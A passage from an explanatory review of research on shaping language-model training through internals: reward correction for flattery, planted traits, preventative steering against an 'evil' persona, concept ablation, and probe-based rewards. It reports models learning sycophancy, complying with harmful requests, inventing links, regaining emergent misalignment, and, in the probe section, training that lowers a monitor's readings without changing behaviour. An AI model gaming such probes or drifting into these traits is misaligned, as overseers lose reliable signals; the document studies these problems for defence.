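E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, r(y) is the reward, and E_π is an average over the trained model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift as the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). To show that the formula given earlier is the best solution, write it for a single prompt as

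π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put that into the first expression, it becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on π. KL is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best solution is π*. Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of the starting model. If the reward is a sum of points for helpfulness and points for flattery, the exponential of the sum is a product, so each concept multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor. Subtracting the flattery points from the reward removes the flattery factor and leaves the helpfulness factor unchanged.

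In the earlier example of two equally likely answers, a lead of 1 point made the better-rated one 7.4 times as likely as the other. If the answers are equally helpful and the extra point is for flattery, the trained model flatters 88% of the time. If the developer subtracts half a point for flattery, the factor falls to 2.7 and the model flatters 73% of the time. Subtracting the full point returns it to 50%, its rate before preference training. A model that flattered 80% of the time before that training would still do so after a full correction.

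This works only if the developer can measure flattery separately from everything else. Suppose the flattery detector also responds to helpfulness, at half strength, and the model is choosing between two answers that don't flatter anyone. One of them finds the missing rent and earns a point for it. Without the correction, the model gives that answer 88% of the time. The correction wrongly removes half of the point, which lowers the rate to 73%.

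Even a perfect detector would not be enough if flattery and helpfulness always occurred together in the data. If the raters had cared only about the rent, subtracting a point for flattery would then cancel the reward for finding the rent. The method therefore depends on the assumption that concepts are independent.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward to subtract from, so the correction goes into the loss. For each pair, training pushes the model towards the preferred answer with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(m), where m measures how far training has moved the model towards that answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The corrected strength is 1 − σ(m + λd), where d is how much more flattering the preferred answer is than the rejected one. At the start m is 0, so the uncorrected strength is 0.5. The correction lowers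 it to 0.12 if λd is 2, and raises it to 0.88 if the less flattering answer was preferred and λd is −2. The model therefore learns less from pairs where flattery can explain the preference, and more from pairs where the less flattering answer was preferred.

### Finding what the preferences reward

Bhalla and colleagues chose what to subtract by searching Dolci, the open post-training dataset for the Olmo 3 models, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, then trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts into 814 clusters. They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 topics according to which clusters were active in either answer. They ignored the preference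 labels when sorting so that the topics would not already reflect the differences between preferred and rejected answers.

For each pair of answers, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. A cluster's score is the average over its features. If a flattery cluster has ten features, of which three pass the threshold only in the preferred answer and one only in the rejected answer, the score is 0.2. The researchers compare a cluster's average score within a topic with its average across all other topics. If the flattery cluster averages 0.15 for business plans and 0.05 for other topics, the difference is 0.10. Preferred answers may be longer, which would make many features more likely to appear in them, so the researchers don't compare the score with zero. The drawback is that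 if the preferred answers were more flattering by the same amount in every topic, the difference would be zero.

There are more than 400,000 combinations of topic and cluster, so some large differences will occur by chance. The researchers keep a combination only if the difference has the same sign in both halves of the data. This filter is weak by itself, since a meaningless difference would pass it about half the time. They also rank the remaining combinations by the smaller of the two differences, which favours effects that are large in both halves.

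A language model then labels the clusters, and a person reads sample prompts and answers to judge whether the model being trained should learn the pattern. Another version of the search starts from types of prompt, which helps with this judgement. Knowing only that preferred answers contain more refusals is not very informative, because refusals are desirable for unsafe requests but not for harmless requests for advice.

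To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the pairs with DPO and measured how much each cluster's activity changed in its answers. Predictions from the search by response topic explained 90% of the variation in these changes, and those from the search by prompt type explained 58%. Some agreement is expected, because DPO makes a model's answers more like the preferred ones. The predictions and measurements also relied on the same kind of autoencoder features, so a concept missing from the dictionary would be missing from both.

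### Correcting planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their corrections on five traits they had planted: constant talk of goblins, cheerfulness, avoidance of conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of Dolci's example answers to show it and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the preferred answer showed it. They changed the example answers as well because preference optimisation cannot easily strengthen a behaviour that the model almost never shows. For instance, multiplying a probability of 1 in 10,000 by 7.4 still leaves it below 1 in 1,000.

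The model learned every trait. In the goblin experiment, half the answers to one set of test questions mentioned goblins before any correction. The researchers then repeated the preference training with four interventions: subtracting a feature score from the reward, steering, inoculation prompting and token filtering. These generally reduced the traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait and method. Asked to explain sarcoidosis for a five-year-old, the uncorrected model described sneaky goblins gathering in the lungs. The model trained with the corrected reward described clumps of cells like balls of cotton.

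Token filtering was less reliable for the broad traits, such as formality, which run through a whole answer as flattery does.

These conditions favoured the method. The two answers in each new pair came from the same model with the same instructions, apart from the trait, so the trait was nearly independent of everything else. The researchers also built their detectors from synthetic answers by that model, GPT-4.1-mini, and used a closely related judge to score the results. On held-out examples, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. The same directions varied widely in how well they worked for steering. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best steering score was 1.58 for overconfidence and 0.20 for avoidance of conflict.

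Reward correction that reduces excessive hedging may also remove justified caution. In one sample, a user asked for a legal case about falsified testimony that had helped to make marijuana illegal. A model trained to hedge excessively gave a vague and heavily qualified answer. After reward correction, the model confidently named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", but the real *Dudley and Stephens* is an English case about cannibalism at sea. A single answer can't establish that the correction had this side effect, but counting hedging words would miss this kind of error.

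*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives another reason not to rely too much on planted traits. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known trait so that researchers can test tools on it. The researchers retrained three such models on data generated by a different procedure. Interpretability tools revealed the trait less clearly in all three, and the ranking of the training methods changed. Success with one planted version of a trait may not carry over to another version, let alone to a habit that arises by accident.

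### Unwanted habits from a real dataset

Dolci itself was a more realistic test, since nobody had planted anything in it. The search found that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests. DPO on this data made the model comply more often with harmful requests in public safety tests. In one example, the model refused a request before DPO but complied afterwards, with disclaimers. DPO also made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, which a developer would welcome, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals.

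When the researchers searched by prompt type, they found narrower patterns, often covering only about 0.1% of the pairs. The preferred answers in these groups included flattery about users' physics ideas, questionable fan fiction, correct identification of the benchmark a question came from, or links on sensitive topics. Almost all the links that the trained model produced were invented. Nobody had to name these concepts beforehand, which is the main advantage that supporters claim for feature-level tools. However, the main experiments don't test whether a language model would have found the same patterns just by reading samples of the pairs.

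Bhalla and colleagues then tried to restore the safeguards in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Only reward correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low, and it preserved much of the accuracy gained from DPO. A stronger correction could make the model refuse harmful requests more often than before DPO, whereas filtering can only remove a lesson from the data. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and steering worked well only after a redesign. The largest model was trained on a different preference dataset, so the results do not come from Dolci alone.

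Formatting provides the clearest evidence about selectivity, because a program can count it exactly. In separate runs, the researchers targeted bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. Token filtering and reward correction came closest to restoring the formatting rates from before DPO, with little loss of accuracy. But the methods generally also strongly affected kinds of formatting they did not target, so a developer who wanted fewer emojis might lose tables as well.

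Linear probes meant to detect one kind of formatting seemed to detect formatting in general. Autoencoder features had smaller side effects but also reduced the target less. Bhalla and colleagues attribute both results to feature splitting, where one feature might cover bold text in Markdown and another bold text in LaTeX. Some of the side effects may come from poor detectors. On held-out tokens, the linear probes used in training had F1 scores of 0.67 for bold text and 0.60 for tables, while a more complex type of probe scored 0.93 and nearly 1.

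The four narrower habits were harder to correct. Each declined on average under its best intervention, but only the decline in invented links was statistically significant. Picking the best of several interventions for each habit also tends to overstate how well a developer would do with any single intervention.

Reward correction had little effect on general sycophancy. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and DPO changed this only slightly. Correction returned sycophancy to roughly its pre-DPO level, and stronger corrections lowered the model's accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. The tilt predicts this return when the habit comes from an earlier stage of training, but in theory a stronger correction should have pushed sycophancy below that level. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few clear examples of sycophancy for the correction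 to be effective.

Increasing a trait was easier. As the researchers strengthened the reward for playfulness, the model became steadily more playful, but its general test scores fell roughly in proportion. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that future methods need to represent how concepts relate to one another, for example that tables and emojis are both kinds of formatting. Since Goodfire has a commercial interest in these methods, the failures it reports are probably the most trustworthy part of the study.

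Researchers outside Goodfire have tested parts of this approach. Separate groups have found support for inoculation prompting and token filtering. Bhalla and colleagues write that earlier work by Movva and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues used interpretability tools to describe datasets, but did not check the descriptions in a large post-training run. These studies independently support the components, but they do not replicate the whole procedure or the Dolci results. Dolci and the models are public, so other groups can attempt a replication.

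### Tracing a learned concept to training examples

A developer looking for the examples that caused an unwanted habit can't always find them by searching for the concept. When Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs that matched fan fiction, DPO still strengthened the habit somewhat. They found much more fan fiction among the earlier fine-tuning examples, and suspect that other preference pairs amplified what the model had already learned.

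*Concept-level data attribution* estimates how each training example changes a concept score. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one example and c the gradient of a score for flattery. A small training step of size ε moves the weights by −εg, so the flattery score changes by about

−ε (c · g)

If c is (1, 2), an example with gradient (−1, −1) raises the flattery score by 3ε, while one with gradient (2, −1) leaves it unchanged. The calculation doesn't require judging whether the example's text is flattering, so in principle it could reveal examples that a search for words or features related to the concept would miss, such as number sequences that carry a preference for owls. But an example's effect depends on when it appears in training and what else the model is trained on, so a developer still has to remove the suspected examples and retrain to confirm the cause.

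Bhalla and colleagues cite two recent methods of this general kind, *Concept Influence* by Kowal and colleagues and *Probe-Based Data Attribution* by Xiao and Aranguri. Each shares an author with *Anatomy of Post-Training*, so neither is fully independent of it. Bhalla and colleagues used a sycophancy probe from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* to look for other causes of sycophancy in Dolci's preference pairs. They found few clear examples beyond those about physics, which pointed to an earlier stage of training instead.

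### Choosing data to produce a wanted structure

Attribution starts with the data and estimates their effect on the model. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead choose a change in the network's internal structure and calculate which data should produce it. Both work at Timaeus, a research group, and helped write the paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that called for "learning to write" structure through data.

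Their central quantity is the *susceptibility*, which measures how much some aspect of the network's structure responds when an example gets slightly more weight in training. To estimate it, they make many small random changes to the trained weights and record how the loss on the example varies together with a measure of the structure. If χ is the table of all these responses, a small change dh in the data should change the structure by

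dμ = χ · dh

The researchers can then solve for dh. Suppose each unit of flattering letters added raises a flattery measure by 2 and a warmth measure by 1, while each unit of warm letters raises flattery by 1 and warmth by 2. To raise warmth by 1 without changing flattery, they would add two-thirds of a unit of warm letters and remove one-third of a unit of flattering ones. If both kinds of letter changed the two measures in the same ratio, no mixture of them could change warmth alone.

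Wang and Murfet first tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the *induction circuit*, a group of components that continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" has already appeared in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "cat" when "the" appears again. Giving no weight to the tokens most closely tied to the circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form earlier and more strongly. But every altered model ended with a higher loss on the original data than the unaltered one, and suppressing the circuit also changed how the model responded to numbers and word endings.

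The other experiment addresses underspecification. Small transformers had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing the model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts brackets accepts them.

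Singular learning theory predicts that training will favour the simpler of two rules that fit the data equally well. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would make one rule more complex relative to the other. One useful kind was a correctly nested sequence with two extra closing brackets at the end, and another had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules reject both kinds of sequence. Unlike the conflicting examples in the two-cue problem, these sequences don't contradict either rule, so any effect they have on which rule a model learns must have another cause.

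The researchers trained 100 models on each version of the data. With the original data, the models correctly rejected 31% of the left-out sequences on average. With the extra "almost nested" examples, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. With the "almost equal" examples, which were meant to encourage nesting, the average rose to 49.7%. Data consistent with both rules can therefore change which rule a model learns.

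Control was much weaker in the direction a developer would want, and it worked through a different mechanism than planned. The "almost equal" examples were supposed to make the counting rule more complex, but they made both rules simpler, especially the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which is exact only for tiny changes, may have failed because the changes were large. They added 76,000 examples to a dataset of 200,000 and removed many of the originals.

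They also relied on prior knowledge to find the useful examples. They compared models that already used each rule, and they used the left-out sequences to identify those models. A developer who had such sequences could instead add them to the training data with correct labels. Patterning would be more valuable if developers could recognise an unwanted structure without already having the test that exposes it.

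The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Measuring the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for efficient training grows with the square of model size, while the computation needed to measure one checkpoint grows roughly in proportion to model size. They also propose training a smaller model to predict the susceptibilities, or adjusting the data only during short critical periods of training.

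## Experiments that alter activations or gradients during fine-tuning

Developers can also change a network's activations or gradient while it trains. McGrath illustrates why this might help with a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time, and the developer wants only the arithmetic.

### Splitting a gradient into features

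To see what a text would teach, McGrath gives each sparse autoencoder feature a score. Let d be the feature's direction, z_t its strength on token t, and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at that token. For a text of T tokens, the score is

(1/T) · Σ_t z_t ⟨d, g_t⟩

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative score means that training on the text would strengthen the feature.

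Here is an example with invented numbers. A text has two tokens, "12" and "matey". The arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0), with strength 2 on "12" and 0 on "matey". The pirate feature has direction (0, 1), with strengths 0 and 3. The gradient is (−0.6, −0.1) at "12" and (−0.1, −0.8) at "matey". The scores are then

arithmetic: (2 · (−0.6) + 0 · (−0.1)) / 2 = −0.6

pirate: (0 · (−0.1) + 3 · (−0.8)) / 2 = −1.2

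Training on this text would strengthen both features, and by this measure it would strengthen pirate speech twice as much. When Goodfire scored a real text of this kind, features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So" also gained strength, though neither had much to do with the lesson.

Each term in the score estimates how the loss would change if the feature's contribution to the activation grew. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used nearly the same formula to explain a medical model's predictions, and compared its ranking of features with a ranking by the effect of removing each one. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.976 on 30 documents, so the formula seems to identify the influential features well. However, McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky", and a feature that is inactive on a text always scores zero, even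 if training on that text would strengthen it. The score might therefore miss a hidden lesson like the preference for owls transmitted through number sequences.

### Why deleting a direction from the gradient fails

Given these scores, a developer might delete the pirate direction d from the gradient g, which means replacing g with g − ⟨g, d⟩d if d has length 1. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with two of Goodfire's founders, McGrath says that this works very poorly. The network has components that support pirate speech at many layers, so if the developer deletes the direction halfway through the network, training uses a later component.

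Deleting a direction from the gradient can fail to prevent a behavior if the model can learn it through another direction. Suppose that the logit for pirate speech, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, is a + b, where a and b are the model's strengths along two directions. Both start at 0, and every example raises them equally. When the logit reaches 4 in ordinary training, a and b are both 2. If the developer deletes the first direction from the gradient, a stays at 0 and b rises to 4. Training takes twice as long, but the model talks like a pirate just as much. A developer who monitored only the first direction would think that the intervention had worked.

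Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on a real model in *Shifting the Gradient*. The researchers, who included McGrath, came from Goodfire and MATS, a research training programme. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona. They found a direction for the trait by comparing average activations. Another language model graded the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100.

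After one pass through the data, ordinary training produced a score of 90.0. Training with the evil direction deleted from the gradient at every layer and token produced 89.6. The model presumably learned the trait along other directions, since the deletion covered every layer and the model cannot simply have used the same direction in a later one.

Reversing this part of the gradient had a much larger effect than deleting it. Forcing it to push away from evil at every step gave a score of 0.5, while forcing it to push towards evil gave a score of 97.7 even on ordinary data. The same manipulations along a random direction changed almost nothing. The evil direction therefore affects what the model learns, but forcing the gradient is not a practical defence, because training for more than one pass through the data made the model incoherent in both cases.

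### Supplying the concept during training

A developer can also supply the concept instead of blocking it, which leaves little for the weights to learn. Inoculation prompting supplies it with an instruction. *Preventative steering* adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares the added vector to a constant dose that reduces how strongly training pushes the weights in that direction.

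With a logistic loss, an example of pirate speech produces a gradient of size 1 − σ(m), where m is the logit for pirate speech and σ is the logistic function. If steering raises the logit from 0 to 4, the size falls from 0.5 to about 0.018, a factor of about 28. Steering towards pirate speech does not help the model with arithmetic, so the gradient for arithmetic stays large.

In this simple model, steering slows learning of the unwanted behavior but does not stop it. Suppose the model starts at a logit of 0, so it talks like a pirate half the time, and training uses a step size of 0.1. After 100 steps of ordinary training, it talks like a pirate about 90% of the time. If the developer instead trains it for 100 steps with steering and then removes the steering, it does so 54% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the figures are 99% and 74%.

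*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more general account of when interventions work. It is part of a wider dispute about training on model internals. Nanda argues that gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If the model can only do well on the training data by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by learning what the developer wants, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the wanted solution is to learn.

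This explains why deletion works so poorly on pirate arithmetic. Every example contains pirate words, and a model cannot predict them without representing pirate speech somehow. Preventative steering lets the model use the added vector to predict them. The insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly malicious was different, because a model could fit it by learning only to write insecure code. Nanda expects interventions to be most useful in cases like this, where they need only shift training towards a narrower lesson. He presents this as an intuition that needs testing, and he helped develop concept ablation, one of the methods it favours.

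### How well preventative steering works

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi tested it on a task where the wanted and unwanted lessons are closely related. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 differently worded questions and answers for each. Learning new facts can also make a model more likely to make things up, because new facts are hard for it to distinguish from inventions.

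Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more. Steering the finished model until hallucination returned to its original level cut accuracy to 37%. Preventative steering reduced hallucination by the same amount with 79% accuracy, and it preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy on the new facts was still 14 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, though Chen and Arditi call the side effects minor.

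They also used preventative steering while training on ordinary medical answers, which did not encourage any bad trait. Scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell to about zero, below their level without steering. So steering can do more than prevent new learning. Less sycophancy is welcome, but a developer who steers against a trait as a precaution may change the model even when the data are harmless.

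Grant and colleagues measured selectivity by putting all the answers in their evil dataset in capital letters. A selective method would block evil and let the model learn the capitals. To compare preventative steering and inoculation prompting with similar side effects, they set the strength of each so that it let through roughly half the capitals.

| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
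|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after training (0 to 100) | 91.9 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Capital letters after training | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Loss on evil answers before training, with the vector or prompt in place | 3.70 | 3.97 | 3.36 |

Stronger settings almost eliminated evil but also prevented the model from learning to write in capital letters. This is a serious failure of selectivity, because capital letters have nothing to do with malice. A developer might expect more trouble with closely related concepts, such as flattery and warmth. The choice of direction still mattered, since a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score in place and a sycophancy vector left 95%.

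The losses in the table do not fully fit the idea that steering leaves little to learn. If the added vector made the evil answers easier to predict, the loss should fall, as it does with inoculation prompting. With preventative steering, the loss fell only at low strengths and was lowest at 0.75. At the strength of 2 used in the table, it was higher than with no defence, yet protection kept increasing at greater strengths. In related runs, the evil score was 63.3 at a strength of 1 and 2.8 at a strength of 9.

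Grant and colleagues suggest that a strong vector adds more of the trait than the training data contain, so training shifts the model against the trait to compensate. Suppose the training text has a trait strength of 1, and the loss is the squared distance from it. If the model's own strength is w and steering adds ε, training moves w towards 1 − ε. When ε is 1, w goes to 0 and the model learns none of the trait. When ε is 2, w goes to −1, and the model is biased against the trait once the steering is removed.

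Two other measurements fit this explanation. Training with steering moved the model's activations away from evil, whereas ordinary training moved them towards it. When the researchers continued training a model that was already evil, steering left its score 61 points lower than training without a defence did. The equivalent figure for inoculation prompting with three alternating prompts was 0.7 points. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt did somewhat better but still removed much less of the trait than steering did. Overshooting does not explain all of the protection, which weakened but did not disappear when the researchers deleted the evil direction from the gradient during steered training.

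Results varied widely by trait and model. In Qwen3-4B, steering reduced the pirate speech score from 95.2 to 2.5, but steering of the same strength only reduced the hallucination score from 99.2 to 98.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation prompting.

Developers can partly predict whether an added vector will protect against a trait by checking, before training, whether it makes the gradient push against that trait. This check correctly indicated that an evil vector would also protect against sycophancy, and that a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. But it also suggested that steering would work for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, where steering only reduced the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0.

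### Side effects on refusals

MMLU scores can stay steady while other behaviour changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues, who worked at Google and several American universities and colleges, looked for changes in how often models refuse harmful requests. They trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while steering them at a range of strengths.

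Steering suppressed the traits only partly. Fine-tuning without steering raised them to between 89% and 100%. The strongest steering tested reduced sycophancy to 28% in the Llama model, but only to 60% and 76% in the smaller and larger Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three. Chen and Arditi had brought hallucination back to its original level, but they steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only one. The datasets also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number of layers mattered.

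Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model. Most of the drop occurred at steering strengths where hallucination was still above 96%. This side effect made the model safer, but a developer who checked only hallucination and MMLU would have missed it. Fine-tuning on the hallucinated answers seems to have damaged the model's refusals, so steering may largely have prevented that damage.

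Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. In the Llama model, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on a second test fell. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on the second test rose from 42% to 59%, but the HarmBench success rate did not change overall. Each result comes from a single training run and the researchers give no confidence intervals, so the small differences may be noise. The results still show that developers need several safety tests to evaluate an intervention that targets sycophancy.

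### Removing a concept while the model trains

Deletion can work better if it acts on the activations and the model has something else to learn from. *Concept ablation* removes a concept's contribution to the activations during fine-tuning, so later layers can't use it. Mu and Chen, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied this to models that use discharge notes to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The notes' templates and separators may correlate with deaths in one hospital's records without indicating anything about a patient's health.

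The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 8,192 features on the models' activations. A language model labelled every feature three times, and they selected only those that it labelled each time as artefacts of formatting or anonymisation and as unrelated to mortality. Examples include line breaks and the placeholders that replace names. During fine-tuning, they changed each activation h to

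h − Σ_j z_j d_j

where the sum covers the artefact features, z_j is a feature's strength and d_j its direction. They froze the autoencoder and all the layers up to that point and trained only the layers above. The finished model continues to subtract these features when it is in use, whereas a developer who uses preventative steering removes the vector after training.

This task meets Nanda's condition because a model can predict deaths reasonably well without the artefacts. A note contains plenty of legitimate evidence, such as a diagnosis of metastatic cancer or a remark that the patient can walk unaided. Removing artefact features improved one model's predictions, while a control that removed the same number of mortality-related features made them worse.

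The benefits were modest. Mu and Chen ran significance tests on eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. When the models flagged every patient with a predicted risk above 50%, ablation significantly improved the F1 score in five comparisons. But when the researchers chose the best threshold for each model, none of the improvements was significant. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases, did not improve significantly either, although another ranking measure did in four comparisons. The clearest gain was in the predicted risks, which came closer to the actual outcomes in seven of the eight comparisons.

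Mu and Chen also tried deleting the artefacts from the notes before training, a remedy that uses data alone. In one version of ClinicalBERT, the smaller of their two models, this did about as well as ablation on the precision–recall measure (0.245 against 0.246) and on F1 with the best threshold (0.300 for both). Deletion gave less accurate predicted risks, however, and helped less consistently across models. Feature-level ablation therefore had a small advantage over cleaning the text, even for artefacts that are easy to see. All the notes came from one institution and each model had a single random seed, so the study cannot show whether ablation would help at a new hospital, the problem that motivated it.

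### Penalising new features

Preventative steering and concept ablation both require a developer to choose the unwanted concept. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* describes a method that does not. It penalises the image model CLIP for activating features that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning, but lets it strengthen or weaken the others freely. A second penalty applies when an activation changes in a way that the autoencoder's features cannot express. If Δr is the change in the activation, Δs the change in the feature strengths and W the decoder, the second penalty is proportional to

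|Δr − WΔs|²

It prevents the model from avoiding the first penalty by moving in directions that the dictionary does not cover.

In one example, the original model mistook a picture of a pirate ship for a schooner. Its features for both kinds of ship were active, but the schooner feature was stronger. Fine-tuning with the penalties made the pirate ship feature stronger than the schooner feature and corrected the answer, without erasing the schooner feature.

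Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 68.3% to 81.3%. It lowered average accuracy on four harder variants, which include sketches and unusual images, from 59.5% to 59.1%. Fine-tuning with the feature penalties gave 82.9% on ImageNet and 64.6% on the variants. But a penalty on the squared size of the change in activations, which uses no features, gave 82.8% and 64.5%. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from keeping the activations close to their original values.

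The autoencoder gave finer control over which features changed. Fine-tuning with its penalties preserved 78% of the features active in the original model, compared with 67% for the plain penalty and 19% for ordinary fine-tuning. The autoencoder penalties also seemed to do better on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, scoring 38.1 (standard deviation 1.6 across runs) against 34.7 for the plain penalty. The original CLIP model was weak on these photographs and had more to learn.

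Because nobody has to name the unwanted concepts, a method like this could in principle catch lessons that nobody anticipated. It would still miss some, because if an assistant's answer already activates a feature for praise, the first penalty lets training strengthen that feature without limit. The experiments used only images, so they do not show how well the method would work on a language model's behavior.

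### Longer training

An intervention that works in a short run may fail in a longer one. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises a chosen set of sparse autoencoder features during fine-tuning to try to prevent emergent misalignment. The penalty strongly suppressed misalignment over one pass through the data, but misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even when the penalty was large.

On Nanda's account this should have been a favourable case, because the model could lower its loss by learning the narrow task alone. The result suggests that training may favour the easier solution only at first. Once the model has learned most of the narrow task, training to reduce any remaining loss can still push it towards a way around the penalty.

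*BLOCK-EM* tested whether the layers after the penalised one caused misalignment to return. With layers 21 to 32 frozen and only the first 20 trained, it still returned. The trained layers might have learned to carry misalignment through other features or through directions that the chosen features did not cover. The chosen features might also have changed meaning during training.

Mu and Chen's design avoids both problems by freezing the autoencoder and the layers that feed it, although this prevents those layers from learning anything useful. The upper layers could still have learned to recover the formatting from whatever the subtraction left behind. Mu and Chen trained for five passes through the data but did not report testing whether this happened.

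McGrath says Goodfire has found ways to modify the flow of gradients that training had not circumvented in the company's experiments. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the company was withholding some details, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it wanted to be able to stop if the methods proved dangerous. Outside researchers cannot test methods that Goodfire has not published, so this claim is weaker evidence than the published experiments.

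## Experiments that use internal probes as a training signal

Goodfire has published one of its training methods in detail. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a feature score from an existing reward, but Goodfire uses probes to grade what a model writes, and those grades are the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen went further and used probes as the only signal for training a model to be harmless or honest. With either method, training might change what the probe measures without changing the model's behaviour. How likely that is depends partly on how the probe's score is used in training.

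### Rewards and gradients

Suppose a probe gives answer y a flattery score s(y), and the developer wants the average score to fall. The model's weights affect this average in two ways, because they determine how often the model gives each answer and also which activations it computes along the way. The gradient of the average score has a term for each:

E[ s(y) · ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∇ s(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, and E is an average over the model's answers. Reinforcement learning uses only the first term, which makes answers with low flattery scores more likely. If the developer instead adds the score to the loss and lets gradients flow through the probe, training uses the second term, which changes the model's activations for an answer it has already given. This doesn't necessarily change behaviour, but it can, because the activations also affect what the model writes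 next.

Suppose the model flatters half the time, and the probe reads 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a candid one. One adjustable number, a, sets the log-odds of flattery. Another, b, lowers the probe's reading by the same amount for every answer without changing the text. If p is the probability of flattery, the average reading is p − b, which training is meant to lower. When the reading is used as a reward, training changes only a, and the model flatters less. If gradients flow through the probe instead, training changes only b, so the readings improve but the model flatters as much as before.

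A developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model while the copy processes the new model's answers. Changes in the new model's activations then can't affect the score unless they change the text. This rules out the shift in b, though the new model might still learn to write text that makes the probe give a wrong score. The copy receives only the text, so the probe also can't detect why the new model wrote it.

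### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and five colleagues at Goodfire used a frozen copy to reduce hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements of fact. They chose hallucinations because the usual reward is expensive: a person, or a model with a search engine, has to check every claim in a long answer.

The researchers gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, about 21,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out roughly 65 checkable claims in each of Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. It judged 23% of about 5 million claims to be unsupported. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair these errors. The researchers then trained four probes to predict Gemini's judgements from Gemma's activations.

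In each round of training, Gemma answers a question, and the first probe locates the claims in the answer, such as a date or the name of a court case. The second probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When the estimate is at least 0.7, the training program shows Gemma the claim in a separate context and prompts it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemma writes 32 responses. A third probe grades corrections and a fourth grades retractions, both using the activations of the frozen copy. Each response's reward is the estimated probability that it resolves the error, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

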